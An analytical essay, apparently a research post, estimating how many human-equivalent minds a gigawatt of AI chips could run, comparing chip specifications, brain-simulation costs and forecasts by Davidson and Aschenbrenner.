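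The Rubin figure comes from NVIDIA's claim that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 of the chips, which is 2.5 kilowatts each. The chip alone may draw 2.3 kilowatts, and *NVIDIA 在 OCP 开放 Vera Rubin 机架设计* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report from 电子产品世界, gives the rack's design power as 250 kilowatts, or 3.5 kilowatts for each of its 72 chips before the building's cooling. NVIDIA gets the lower figure by using its power-management system, MaxLPS. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, an article on NVIDIA's own blog, says that MaxLPS fits up to 40% more chips into the same number of megawatts by managing power across chips, racks and workloads. This works only if the chips don't all need their maximum power at once. If every rack drew 250 kilowatts, and cooling and power losses added the 40% that Epoch AI assumes, each Rubin would need 4.9 kilowatts and a gigawatt would power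 about 200,000 of them.

The counts below use the table's all-in power figures, which are at the low end and so make the counts higher. Using Epoch AI's overheads instead would cut the H100 counts by about a fifth and the GB300 counts by about two fifths. Running every Rubin rack at its full 250 kilowatts would halve the Rubin counts.

Stargate Abilene is an actual site that can be used to check these figures. Epoch AI estimates its computing capacity at 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s on 1.2 gigawatts. At 16 bits, where the GB200 matches the GB300, that would take 800,000 GB200s, with only 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment. At 8 bits, it would take 400,000 chips at 3 kilowatts each, which is much closer to the result from Epoch AI's multipliers. The Abilene estimate is therefore probably for 8-bit arithmetic, which would make the worked example's 10^12 operations per joule a better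 match for 16-bit arithmetic than the comparison with Abilene suggested.

### From chips to human-equivalents

An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s. If C is also 10^15, each chip runs one human-equivalent at full utilization, and a gigawatt of H100s runs 700,000. On the same assumptions, a gigawatt of GB300s runs 1.2 million and a gigawatt of Rubins runs 1.6 million, roughly double the H100 figure after four years of chip development.

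Full utilization is unrealistic. At Epoch AI's range of 5% to 30% utilization for inference, the number of minds the H100s could run falls to between 35,000 and 210,000. The next table applies that range to all three chips. Its last column shows the Rubin at 4-bit precision, the most generous reading of the specifications.

| C (FLOP/s) | H100, 16 bits | GB300, 16 bits | Rubin, 16 bits | Rubin, 4 bits |
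|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3.5–21 million | 5.9–35 million | 8–48 million | 70–420 million |
| 10^15 | 35,000–210,000 | 59,000–350,000 | 80,000–480,000 | 700,000–4.2 million |
| 10^17 | 350–2,100 | 590–3,500 | 800–4,800 | 7,000–42,000 |
| 10^21 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | 0.7–4 |

If C is 10^15, even the best case in the table reaches less than a tenth of the 50 million brains that the same gigawatt could power. A Rubin at 16 bits needs between 2,100 and 12,500 watts for each human-equivalent. If C is 10^13, a Rubin at 16 bits and 30% utilization is almost as efficient as the brain, and at 4 bits it is more efficient than the brain even at 5% utilization. At 30% utilization, a Rubin matches the brain's efficiency when C is about 10^13 at 16 bits, or 8 × 10^13 at 4 bits.

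The bottom row is a different world. At 16 bits, one human-equivalent would take between 2 and 12 gigawatts of Rubins.

### Which kind of FLOP

The Rubin counts are almost nine times as high at 4 bits as at 16, so the choice of column matters. A number format sets how many bits a chip uses for each number. Epoch AI explains that formats with more bits are more precise but take more storage and computing, and that AI developers have been moving to formats with fewer. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. In the usual 4-bit floating-point format, the positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and blocks of neighbouring numbers share a scaling factor that multiplies them all.

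That is crude, but trained AI models still work surprisingly well with it. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6, for example, can run with 4-bit weights.

The precision needed to simulate the brain depends on which part of Carlsmith's count is being computed. With synaptic weights of about five bits or fewer, 4-bit or 8-bit hardware seems sufficient for adding up incoming spikes. AI chips generally multiply in the small format and keep the running total in a larger one. Updating a neuron's voltage takes more precision because each change is so small. If a voltage of 4 is stored in 4 bits, adding 0.1 gives 4.1, which rounds back to 4, so a neuron that charges up slowly would never fire.

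The high speeds in the table come from circuits that only multiply large grids of numbers together, which is most of what an artificial network needs. Equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's don't obviously reduce to that kind of multiplication. For standard 32-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA lists the Rubin at 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about a thirtieth of its 16-bit speed and less than a two-hundredth of its 4-bit speed. If matching a brain required standard 32-bit arithmetic, even the figures in the 16-bit columns would be about 30 times too high.

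Carlsmith doesn't specify a number format for his estimates. The 10^14 FLOP/s he uses for the V100 is a 16-bit speed, which makes 16 bits the natural default, though this is more a convention than a finding. H100-equivalents are ambiguous in the same way. One Rubin equals four H100s at 16 bits and nearly nine at 8 bits, so totals for the same chips can differ widely depending on the format.

### Waiting for memory

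A chip can multiply numbers only after they arrive from memory. At 4 bits, a Rubin can do 3.5 × 10^16 operations a second, while its memory delivers 1.92 × 10^13 bytes a second, so it must do about 1,800 operations per byte to run at full speed. A language model writing for a single user does only four. It has to read its weights again for every token, and it uses each 4-bit weight, which takes up half a byte, for one multiplication and one addition. The chip therefore does about 0.2% of the operations it could.

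The remedy is to serve many sessions at once, so that the chip uses each weight it fetches for all of them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200s. The model's trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and the rack reads them all in just under a millisecond, whether it is serving a handful of sessions or hundreds. The benefit is limited because each session also has its own record of the text so far, the KV cache, which the chips must read for each new token. This cache takes up about 280 megabytes for a text of 8,500 tokens.

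When reading a prompt, unlike when writing a reply, the model can process all the tokens in parallel. It uses each weight for many tokens at once, so arithmetic limits the speed. Operators exploit this by having the chips work on one user's prompt while they wait for the memory reads needed for another user's reply. When a rack does both at once, with requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, Epoch AI finds that adding sessions increases the rack's output up to about 870 sessions. Beyond that, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and more sessions only slow down the others.

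Epoch AI fitted this idealised model to 111 benchmark runs to bring it closer to practice. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of peak arithmetic speed when arithmetic was the bottleneck, but only 30% of peak memory bandwidth when memory was. The low bandwidth figure partly reflects time spent moving data between chips, which the model left out. With these corrections, a rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second. This is an extrapolation, because most of the runs used systems smaller than a full rack.

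The rack's throughput on Kimi K2.6 shows where Epoch AI's utilization range of 5% to 30% might come from. The model has 32 billion active parameters, so it uses about 64 billion FLOP per token. Generating 400,000 output tokens a second takes 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 3.6% of the rack's peak of 7.2 × 10^17. The rack also processes eight input tokens for every output token, and including those brings utilization to 32%. Counting only output tokens as thinking gives roughly the low end of Epoch AI's range, and counting input tokens as well gives the high end.

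*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil 2025) models the trade-off between how fast a system generates successive tokens and how much each token costs, given limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency. A session runs faster when it shares the hardware with fewer others, but the chips then produce fewer tokens in total, so a gigawatt of very fast minds will do less thinking overall than a gigawatt of slower ones. Epoch AI assumes at least 35 tokens a second for each user, about four times the human thinking speed of 8.4.

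For copies of a brain, the tightest limit is memory capacity. The 400,000 Rubins on a gigawatt together have 1.15 × 10^17 bytes of memory. If each mind needs its own 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, one byte for every synapse, only 115 to 1,150 minds fit, although the chips have enough computing power for 1.6 million at a C of 10^15. Adding the slower memory attached to the ordinary processors raises the number that fit to between 420 and 4,200. Memory bandwidth would also be a problem, because the chip has to fetch a synapse's weight each time a spike reaches that synapse. At one FLOP per spike, over 99% of a Rubin's 16-bit capacity would go unused while it waited for data.

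Language models avoid this because their sessions share one set of weights. Even with 128,000 tokens of text, a session of Kimi K2.6 needs only about 4.5 gigabytes of its own memory, so a gigawatt of Rubins could hold about 25 million sessions, far more than the chips could run at once at a useful speed.

An AI might instead learn on the job the way an employee does, by changing its weights. Copies that had learned different things could then no longer share all their weights. If each copy kept its own full 500 gigabytes, a gigawatt of Rubins would hold 230,000 copies. At a C of 10^15, the chips could do enough arithmetic for 80,000 to 480,000 copies, so memory and arithmetic would matter about equally. Copies might store only their differences from a common original, which would take far less memory.

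Benchmarks show that peak FLOP/s is a poor guide to this kind of work. Per watt, the Rubin's peak arithmetic is 1.4 times the GB300's at 16 bits and about double at 4 bits, but Koparkar reports that it handles up to 30 times as much work per megawatt on recorded sessions of AI agents writing code with DeepSeek V4 Pro. NVIDIA made those measurements itself, and the 30-fold gain is at the most favourable point on a curve. The gain was smaller in the industry's MLPerf tests. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports more than ten times the previous generation's agent throughput per watt, but at most double the performance in training. Training reuses each weight for many tokens at once, so its performance should follow the peak figures more closely, as it does here. Agents depend much more on memory, software and the connections between chips.

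The world's stock of chips shows the same gap. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. That estimate uses an index that Epoch AI introduced in November 2026. The index rates chips by their memory and their communication with other chips as well as by FLOP/s (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). In the formula, u has been rising along with E. A fixed range of 5% to 30% for u will miss that rise, and only counting the work that real systems do will capture it.

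### How fast the count is rising

Epoch AI found in 2024 that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had been improving by 40% a year, doubling about every two years. Its *AI energy use* still gives roughly 40%. A separate Epoch AI analysis of chips used for machine learning, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found that efficiency doubled more slowly, every 3.0 years, or 26% a year.

Speed per chip has shown a similar trend. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimates that 16-bit speed has grown 36% a year and attributes this to rising transistor counts, other improvements in manufacturing, and designs specialised for AI. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and a circuit built only to multiply grids of numbers uses less energy fetching and decoding instructions. Shorter number formats and tensor cores,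 which are units specialised for multiplying these grids, brought gains on top of the 36%.

Lower-precision formats now account for much of the improvement in energy efficiency. From the H100 in 2022 to the Rubin in 2026, using the all-in figures above, 16-bit operations per joule rose only 2.2-fold, or about 22% a year. At 8 bits the rise was 4.9-fold, or 49% a year. With each chip in its fastest format, 8 bits for the H100 and 4 for the Rubin, it was nearly tenfold, or 77% a year. Even some of the 16-bit gain comes from using MaxLPS to fit more chips into each megawatt, not from the chips themselves. If a brain FLOP needs 16 bits, progress is likely to be slower than the headline trend.

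Shorter number formats can't keep producing gains at this rate. Going from 16 bits to 4 cut the length of each number by three quarters, and another cut of three quarters would leave a single bit.

Memory has historically improved more slowly than arithmetic, a problem engineers call the memory wall. Between the H100 and the Rubin, memory bandwidth per watt rose 3.2-fold, or about 34% a year, while capacity per watt only doubled, or less than 20% a year. Bandwidth is probably the better guide for minds that share their weights, and capacity for minds that each need a private store.

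If 16-bit efficiency improves by 40% a year, a gigawatt of new chips in late 2030 would do 3.8 times as much arithmetic as a gigawatt of Rubins. At a C of 10^15, it would run between 300,000 and 1.8 million human-equivalents. If efficiency instead doubles every three years, the range is 200,000 to 1.2 million. Matching the 50 million human brains that a gigawatt could power would take about 14 years at 40% a year, even at 30% utilization. That would be around 2040, if chips of the present kind can improve a hundredfold before reaching physical limits.

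## Simulating the biology: the count that comes out near zero

On Stiefel and Coggan's figures, a gigawatt would run about three millionths of one human-equivalent. The count is so low because they start from what it would take to simulate a brain's biology. They argue from this that nobody will build a superintelligence (a machine significantly more intelligent than people) with present chip technology, because no country could supply the power.

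They assume that an intelligent machine must do as much computation per second as a brain, whatever its design, and they explain this by a comparison with pulling a cart. An ox and a car work differently, but moving the cart a given distance takes the same energy. If thinking is like that, a detailed brain simulation is a fair guide to the computing any intelligent machine would need.

### From 10 million neurons to 2.7 gigawatts

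The data come from the Blue Brain Project at EPFL, a Swiss university, which has been building a computer model of a mouse brain that includes its molecules, cells and circuits. Simulating 10 million neurons of cortex took 270 kilowatts and ran about 30,000 times slower than real time, so one second of brain activity took more than eight hours.

Stiefel and Coggan scale this up by the number of neurons. A whole mouse brain has ten times as many neurons as the simulated piece, so simulating it would take 2.7 megawatts. A human brain has a thousand times as many as a mouse's, which raises the power to 2.7 gigawatts. Even then, the simulated person would think 30,000 times slower than a real one, and each second of thought would take nearly 8 × 10^13 joules.

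They then turn the result into a ratio. They put the brain's advantage in energy efficiency at 9 × 10^8, and multiply by 3 × 10^4 to correct for the slow speed, which gives 2.7 × 10^13. This is the factor f in their equation for the power a superintelligence would need:

E = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the 12 watts they allow for one brain. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, and s is how far it has to surpass them. They set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and people often imagine a superintelligence standing to us as we stand to the great apes. For a machine that has to surpass only one person,

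12 W × (2.7 × 10^13) × 1 × 3 = 9.7 × 10^14 W.

For one that has to surpass all eight billion people together,

12 W × (2.7 × 10^13) × (8 × 10^9) × 3 = 7.8 × 10^24 W.

Even the smaller figure is about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

A human-equivalent mind only has to match one person, so G and s are both 1. Running one takes 3.2 × 10^14 watts, so a gigawatt could run about three millionths of a mind.

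Stiefel and Coggan's arithmetic contains an error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2 × 10^8, not the 9 × 10^8 they print. (Their figure would be right for a brain that ran on 3 watts.) The brain's power should cancel out of the calculation, because they divide by it to get f and then multiply by it again in the equation. That leaves 2.7 gigawatts times 30,000, or 8.1 × 10^13 watts, for one person's thinking at normal speed. The correction raises the count to about twelve millionths of a human-equivalent per gigawatt, and lowers their two results to 2.4 × 10^14 and 1.9 × 10^24 watts. The shortfall is far larger than this factor of four, so whether their conclusion holds still depends on the premise. The comparisons below use the corrected figure.

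Stiefel and Coggan think their estimate is generous because the Blue Brain model left out much that they believe matters, including learning, much of the computation in dendrites, and chemical signals that change how neurons respond. They also consider that a machine could reproduce what neurons do without the precise biological detail, which might cut the power needed by a factor of 1,000. A gigawatt would then run about a hundredth of a human-equivalent mind.

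Newer hardware would also help, though less than the advertised speeds of AI chips suggest. The Blue Brain run used about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s of computing capacity, or 5 × 10^9 operations per joule. A Rubin doing standard 32-bit arithmetic performs about ten times as many operations per joule, counting all-in power. If the simulation ran equally well on Rubins, a gigawatt would support about one ten-thousandth of a human-equivalent.

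### How much of the biology to include

The same figures imply that C is 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s, which is 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s scaled up to a human brain and then to normal speed. That is about 4 million times the top of Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about how much biological detail a model needs.

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) examines what it would take to scan a particular person's brain and run a working copy on a computer. It sets out the options as eleven levels, each adding finer detail. The table gives the paper's estimates of the computing needed to run a copy in real time at six of these levels. The last column divides the worked example's 2 × 10^20 useful FLOP/s by each estimate to give the number of copies a gigawatt could run.

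| Level | What the model keeps track of | FLOP/s | Human-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 200,000 |
| 4 | Single neurons and their spikes | 10^18 | 200 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 0.02 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 0.00002 |
| 7 | Also proteins and the activity of genes | 10^26 | 0.000002 |
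| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 2 × 10^-23 |

The numbers in the last column are too high from level 5 down, because they assume 16-bit arithmetic and these models probably need more precision. The compute listed for level 4 may also be too low. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP for each, and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10^19, not the 10^18 they list. But the steps between levels are so large that errors like these hardly matter. The Blue Brain figure falls between levels 5 and 6, about where a model of that kind should be.

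Sandberg and Bostrom enter a question mark for level 1, where a program works directly with high-level information and ignores neurons. An AI system that doesn't copy the brain belongs at this level, so they give no estimate for the case that matters most to the count.

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, the consensus among the experts was that copying a brain would need something between levels 4 and 6. Two participants were more optimistic, and two thought the first copies might need level 8 or 9. The consensus range alone runs from 200 human-equivalents per gigawatt to a fifty-thousandth of one. Copying a particular brain is also harder than what the count requires, because a machine that only has to do someone's job can be a different individual. John Fiala, who proposed the original version of the ladder, thought a copy would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific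 to an individual's brain.

Whether a model can stop at a given level of detail depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. An ordinary computer has it, because small changes in the currents in its circuits don't change the bits. Anyone reproducing what a program does can therefore work with ones and zeros and ignore the currents. A turbulent fluid lacks it, because small eddies affect large ones, so a model that leaves out the small eddies gives wrong results. If the brain has scale separation at the level of spikes, modeling anything below level 4 is unnecessary. Stiefel and Coggan in effect assume that it doesn't. They say that simple model neurons "will certainly not suffice", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still treats the choice of which biological details to include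 as a central unresolved question, seventeen years after the roadmap.

### Brain-sized simulations in 2025 and 2026

Simulations with simple neurons have now reached the size of a human brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. The simulated neurons are at level 4 of the roadmap. Each one adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold.

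The run used 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. TOP500, which ranks supercomputers, lists the whole machine at 42 megawatts on its standard benchmark, so this share would draw about 34 megawatts. A gigawatt could run 29 such simulations if each ran as fast as a real brain. That speed is an assumption, because Feng and colleagues report how long the computer took but not how many seconds of brain activity the simulation covered.

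*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports the speed of a smaller simulation, which modelled patches from 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. It ran on 32 V100 chips, about 15 times slower than real time. At 300 watts a chip, and the same again for the surrounding equipment, the simulation drew roughly 19 kilowatts. Running it in real time would take about 290 kilowatts. If power rose in proportion to the number of synapses, a brain with 100 trillion synapses would take about 1.2 gigawatts, so a gigawatt would run 0.8 of a brain.

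That is a rough extrapolation, and it leaves out the extra communication a larger machine would need. It is still nearly 70,000 times lower than the Blue Brain figure, and it is based on chips that are several generations old. Much of the difference comes from simplifying the neurons. Detailed models are still confined to much smaller brains. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation of mouse cortex with 9 million detailed neurons, which used 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. That is about 60 neurons per node, compared with almost 5 million on LineShine, although LineShine's nodes are much more powerful.

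Most of the work in these simulations is delivering each spike to thousands of scattered places, so arithmetic isn't the bottleneck. CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the peak speed of the nodes it used. Its average message was 357 bytes, while the network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes. To save memory, a program can regenerate its synapses as it runs, as Izhikevich's did. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise name memory capacity and the connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

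Neuromorphic machines, which imitate the brain's design, try to solve this by keeping memory next to the circuits that use it and, in many designs, by doing work only when a spike arrives. IPUs, commercial chips that hold their data in memory spread among the processors, get some of the same benefit. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) reports a simulation of a small patch of cortex that ran 22.7 times faster than real time on four IPUs. Updating the neurons took the smallest share of the time. But the patch, a tiny part of the brain, only just fitted in the four chips' memory, so this speed is a poor guide to what a whole brain would need.

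Stiefel and Coggan expect that machines will need to be closer to biology than today's neuromorphic designs to compete with the brain, perhaps built from large organic molecules. Sandberg estimates that special-purpose hardware can reduce power use by a factor of 10 to 100. On that estimate, a gigawatt would run 8 to 80 simple simulated brains instead of 0.8.

None of these simulated brains can do a person's work, however. Feng and colleagues drew the synapse strengths at random from a bell curve and kept them fixed, so the network has no memories and can't learn. It reproduces patterns of firing in a resting brain, both healthy and epileptic. Futurism's *Computer Brain* quotes Markus Diesmann, who worked on the macaque simulation, as saying that large networks can do "qualitatively different things" from small ones, but nobody has found a way to make one do a job. If a human-equivalent has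 to do a person's cognitive work, the present count from brain simulation is zero at any speed, because nobody has the data to set the connections correctly.

### Whether an AI has to pay the brain's costs

The physicist Lawrence Krauss made an earlier version of the energy argument in 2015, writing that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. At 10 terawatts, a gigawatt would run a ten-thousandth of a human-equivalent. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, replied that such estimates depend almost entirely on the number of operations they assume, and that choosing a number and converting it to watts "will give you any answer you want".

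Sandberg gives several reasons why an AI could use far less power than a brain simulation. Simpler neuron models can reduce the power needed by a factor of about 100, and special-purpose chips by another factor of 10 to 100. The largest savings may come from doing a task without simulating the neurons that a brain would use for it. A person adding up a thousand numbers needs about an hour, during which billions of neurons fire to represent a few digits at a time. A computer stores the numbers directly and finishes in microseconds, with far less computation.

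That example can also test f, the key ratio in Stiefel and Coggan's equation. A thousand additions in an hour take 3.6 seconds each, so at 12 watts each addition uses 43 joules. By their figures, the supercomputer Frontier uses about 1.2 × 10^-11 joules per operation. Computers are therefore about 3 × 10^12 times as efficient as brains when judged by addition, whereas brains are about 7 × 10^12 times as efficient as computers when judged by simulating neurons. Both ratios mostly measure how badly a system does at something it wasn't built for, so neither is good evidence that one can never compete with the other at thinking.

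The cart analogy has the same problem. Moving the cart takes the same work whatever pulls it, but simulating an ox wouldn't show how much fuel a car needs to pull it. The analogy supports starting from the task, whereas Blue Brain used its 270 kilowatts to simulate the biology.

Sandberg also looked for a minimum power that would apply to any machine imitating the brain's dynamics. In one simple model, a network of neurons loses about one bit of information per spike, or about 10^11 bits a second for a whole brain. At Landauer's limit, erasing bits at that rate takes less than a billionth of a watt. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound. It is at least 10 billion times lower than the power the brain uses, so thermodynamics alone provides little argument against AI.

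The brain proves that a system can think on as little power as the brain uses, but AI systems could turn out either more or less efficient than that. His reply also doesn't guarantee that the shortcuts exist for every kind of thinking. It is reasonable to worry that a system which reproduces only the results of human thought will fail in new situations. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. Stiefel and Coggan similarly say that clever algorithms aren't robust, flexible or adaptable enough to count as intelligent, though they wrote that in 2023, when there was less evidence on how much the shortcuts can do.

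### A bound from the price of physics

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics and gave them to AI agents with no human hints. Without AI, a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. For one problem, the agent had to find a paper about black strings (stretched-out relatives of black holes), rework its equations for four dimensions instead of five, and solve them numerically. This took one of that paper's authors about a day.

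OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with web access. The researchers first marked several of its other answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. The whole set cost $116.28 at OpenAI's list prices, or $2.33 a problem.

The price of the work sets an upper limit on the energy it uses, provided the seller at least covers its electricity bill. Rounded up to $3, the price would buy 37.5 kilowatt-hours at 8 cents each if all of it went on electricity. Over an eight-hour working day, that is an average of 4.7 kilowatts, close to the 5 kilowatts per human-equivalent in the worked example. A gigawatt would therefore run at least 210,000 human-equivalents on work of this kind. The real number is probably a good deal higher, because most of the price presumably pays for chips, buildings, staff and profit.

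An eight-hour day of thinking at the rate implied by Blue Brain would take 6.5 × 10^11 kilowatt-hours of electricity, costing about $52 billion.

The count depends on how long the problems would take a person. "A day or less" might often mean two hours, which would cut the count to about 53,000. OpenAI might also sell below cost to win customers, but only a discount of more than ten-billion-fold would reconcile the two figures. The price may also not cover the energy used to train the model, although every copy shares the same training.

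Stiefel and Coggan could reply that physics problems don't count, since they explicitly exclude success in limited domains and say that even building a footpath takes more computation than any AI system of 2023 could perform. But a physicist uses the same kind of brain, at roughly the same wattage, as someone laying a path. If equal results required equal computation, a day of expert physics should have been as far out of AI's reach as anything else people do. If the physics is only a small part of what the brain does that day, and the rest accounts for most of the computation, then the rest isn't needed for the physics and a count of cognitive work can leave it out.

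It is harder to say how much other work would be this cheap. Each of the 50 problems had a definite answer that a program could check, and solving them mostly meant adapting known methods. Chandra and colleagues stress that a physicist also has to decide which questions are worth asking and turn them into calculations, and that agents are poor at switching to a better problem when the first proves too hard. In their experience, human experts still have to set the direction. The test also had limits. Each agent ran only once on each version, and some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems, which might have leaked an answer.

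Longer research tasks cost more. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting cost $26.91 per run on average. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that is at most 336 kilowatt-hours. If a run did only one day of a physicist's work, a gigawatt would still support at least 24,000 human-equivalents. Failed runs do no useful work, however, so this count must be reduced in proportion to the share of runs that fail.

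## Reusing the training cluster: forecasts of the first population of human-level AIs

A company that trains a human-level AI can then use the whole training cluster to run a great many copies of it. Training takes a huge number of chips and several months because the model must process trillions of tokens. A running copy processes only a few tokens a second, so it needs a tiny share of those chips. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2022 that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

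In this approach, C is the compute needed to run the trained model, which can be roughly estimated from the size of the training run. No estimate of the brain's computation is needed.

### Davidson's estimate for GPT-4

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, worked through the numbers for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. He took its training run to be 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, or about 10^7 seconds, so the cluster must have averaged

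3 × 10^25 / 10^7 = 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's size, so Davidson inferred it from Chinchilla scaling, a rule named after a DeepMind model. Under this rule, a given amount of training compute produces the best model with about 20 training tokens per parameter. That gives GPT-4 about 5 × 10^11 parameters, and at 2 FLOP per parameter, each token takes 10^12 FLOP. The cluster could therefore generate 3 million tokens a second. Davidson assumed that all of a person's thinking, writing and speaking amounts to 10 tokens a second, a deliberately generous figure, which gave 300,000 copies.

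Outside estimates put GPT-4's cluster at about 25,000 A100s, the chip before the H100. An A100 is rated at 400 watts. Doubling that to cover the equipment around it gives 20 megawatts for the cluster, so Davidson's figure comes to 15 million human-equivalents per gigawatt, on the tasks GPT-4 could do. The worked example gave 200,000. Most of the difference comes from C, which is 10^13 FLOP/s in Davidson's estimate (10 tokens a second at 10^12 FLOP each) and 10^15 in the worked example.

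Davidson also assumes that chips work as efficiently when generating text as when training. At peak, 25,000 A100s do about 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so the training run used 38% of their capacity. Epoch AI puts utilization during inference at 5% to 30%, so his count is probably somewhat too high.

### Why the model's size drops out

Davidson's result follows from a more general one. Training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token: 2 to run the model, and 4 to work out how each parameter should change. If a model has M parameters and trains on D tokens in T seconds, the cluster delivers 6 × M × D / T FLOP/s. Generating a token takes 2 × M FLOP, so the same cluster can generate

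(6 × M × D / T) / (2 × M) = 3 × D / T tokens per second.

A cluster that took 100 days to train a model on 10 trillion tokens can generate 30 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, regardless of the model's size, which cancels out of the calculation. Dividing the cluster's tokens per second by a person's gives the number of human-equivalents it can run.

Model size still matters indirectly, because under Chinchilla scaling the amount of training data grows in proportion to it. With D = 20 × M, training compute is 6 × M × D = 0.3 × D^2, so D grows with the square root of training compute. If training takes the same time, the number of copies also grows with the square root of training compute. Davidson assumed that each new generation of GPT would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data, and so a hundred times the training compute. He therefore estimated 3 million copies of the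 next model and 30 million of the one after.

Copies per gigawatt fall with each generation unless the chips improve. A cluster a hundred times as large as the last, built from the same chips, runs only ten times as many copies, so it supports a tenth as many human-equivalents per gigawatt.

Several developments since Chinchilla modify the square-root rule. The formula 3 × D / T still holds for sparse models, in which only some parameters are active for each token, but developers may train them on more tokens per active parameter. With 60 tokens per active parameter instead of 20, the same training compute would yield 1.7 times as many copies (the square root of three), although the chips must still store the inactive parameters.

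Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, departs further from the rule because it adds training compute without making the model bigger. The cluster grows while the compute needed per token stays the same, so the number of copies it can run rises in proportion to training compute. AI 2027 projects that post-training, mostly reinforcement learning, will grow from 40% of a leading company's training compute in 2024 to 95% in late 2027.

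Long reasoning has the opposite effect. If a model needs ten times as many tokens as a person to reach the same result, the cluster runs a tenth as many human-equivalents. Reinforcement learning often teaches models to reason for longer, so the two effects partly offset each other.

Davidson also considered a case in which training compute far outgrows the compute needed to run the model. Suppose a human-level AI takes 10^36 FLOP to train but only 10^16 FLOP/s to run. If its owner used another 10^36 FLOP a year to run copies doing software research, that would be enough for 3 trillion copies. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model with that much training would need about 180 times as much compute as the assumed 10^16 FLOP/s to run at 10 tokens a second.

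### A hundred million researchers and a country of geniuses

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in 2024 that AI companies would soon be able to run about 100 million human-equivalents. In a footnote to *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he expected tens of millions of A100-equivalents to be available by 2027, at about $1 an hour each. GPT-4 Turbo cost $0.03 per thousand tokens, or a dollar for 33,000, so he estimated that the chips could generate about a trillion tokens an hour. He put human thought at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, which gives roughly 200 million human-equivalents. He then set aside half the chips for experiments, leaving about 100 million.

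The key assumption is that a token from a human-level model will cost no more than one from GPT-4 Turbo. Aschenbrenner gave two reasons. GPT-4 already cost less than GPT-3 had at its release, although it was far more capable. He also argued that under Chinchilla scaling the cost of a token rises only with the square root of training compute, and that algorithms were improving fast enough to cancel the rise.

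A trillion tokens an hour takes about 30 million A100-equivalents. Aschenbrenner counts an H100 as two to three A100s. He allows a kilowatt for each H100-equivalent in Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. The fleet would then draw 10 to 15 gigawatts, so the forecast works out to 13 to 20 million human-equivalents per gigawatt.

That is close to Davidson's figure, but only because two large differences cancel. Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at 1.7 tokens a second, a sixth of Davidson's rate. But his chips are also much slower, generating about 9 tokens a second for each A100, compared with 120 in Davidson's estimate. OpenAI's profit and other costs explain some of that gap, and the rest is probably because generating text is much less efficient than training.

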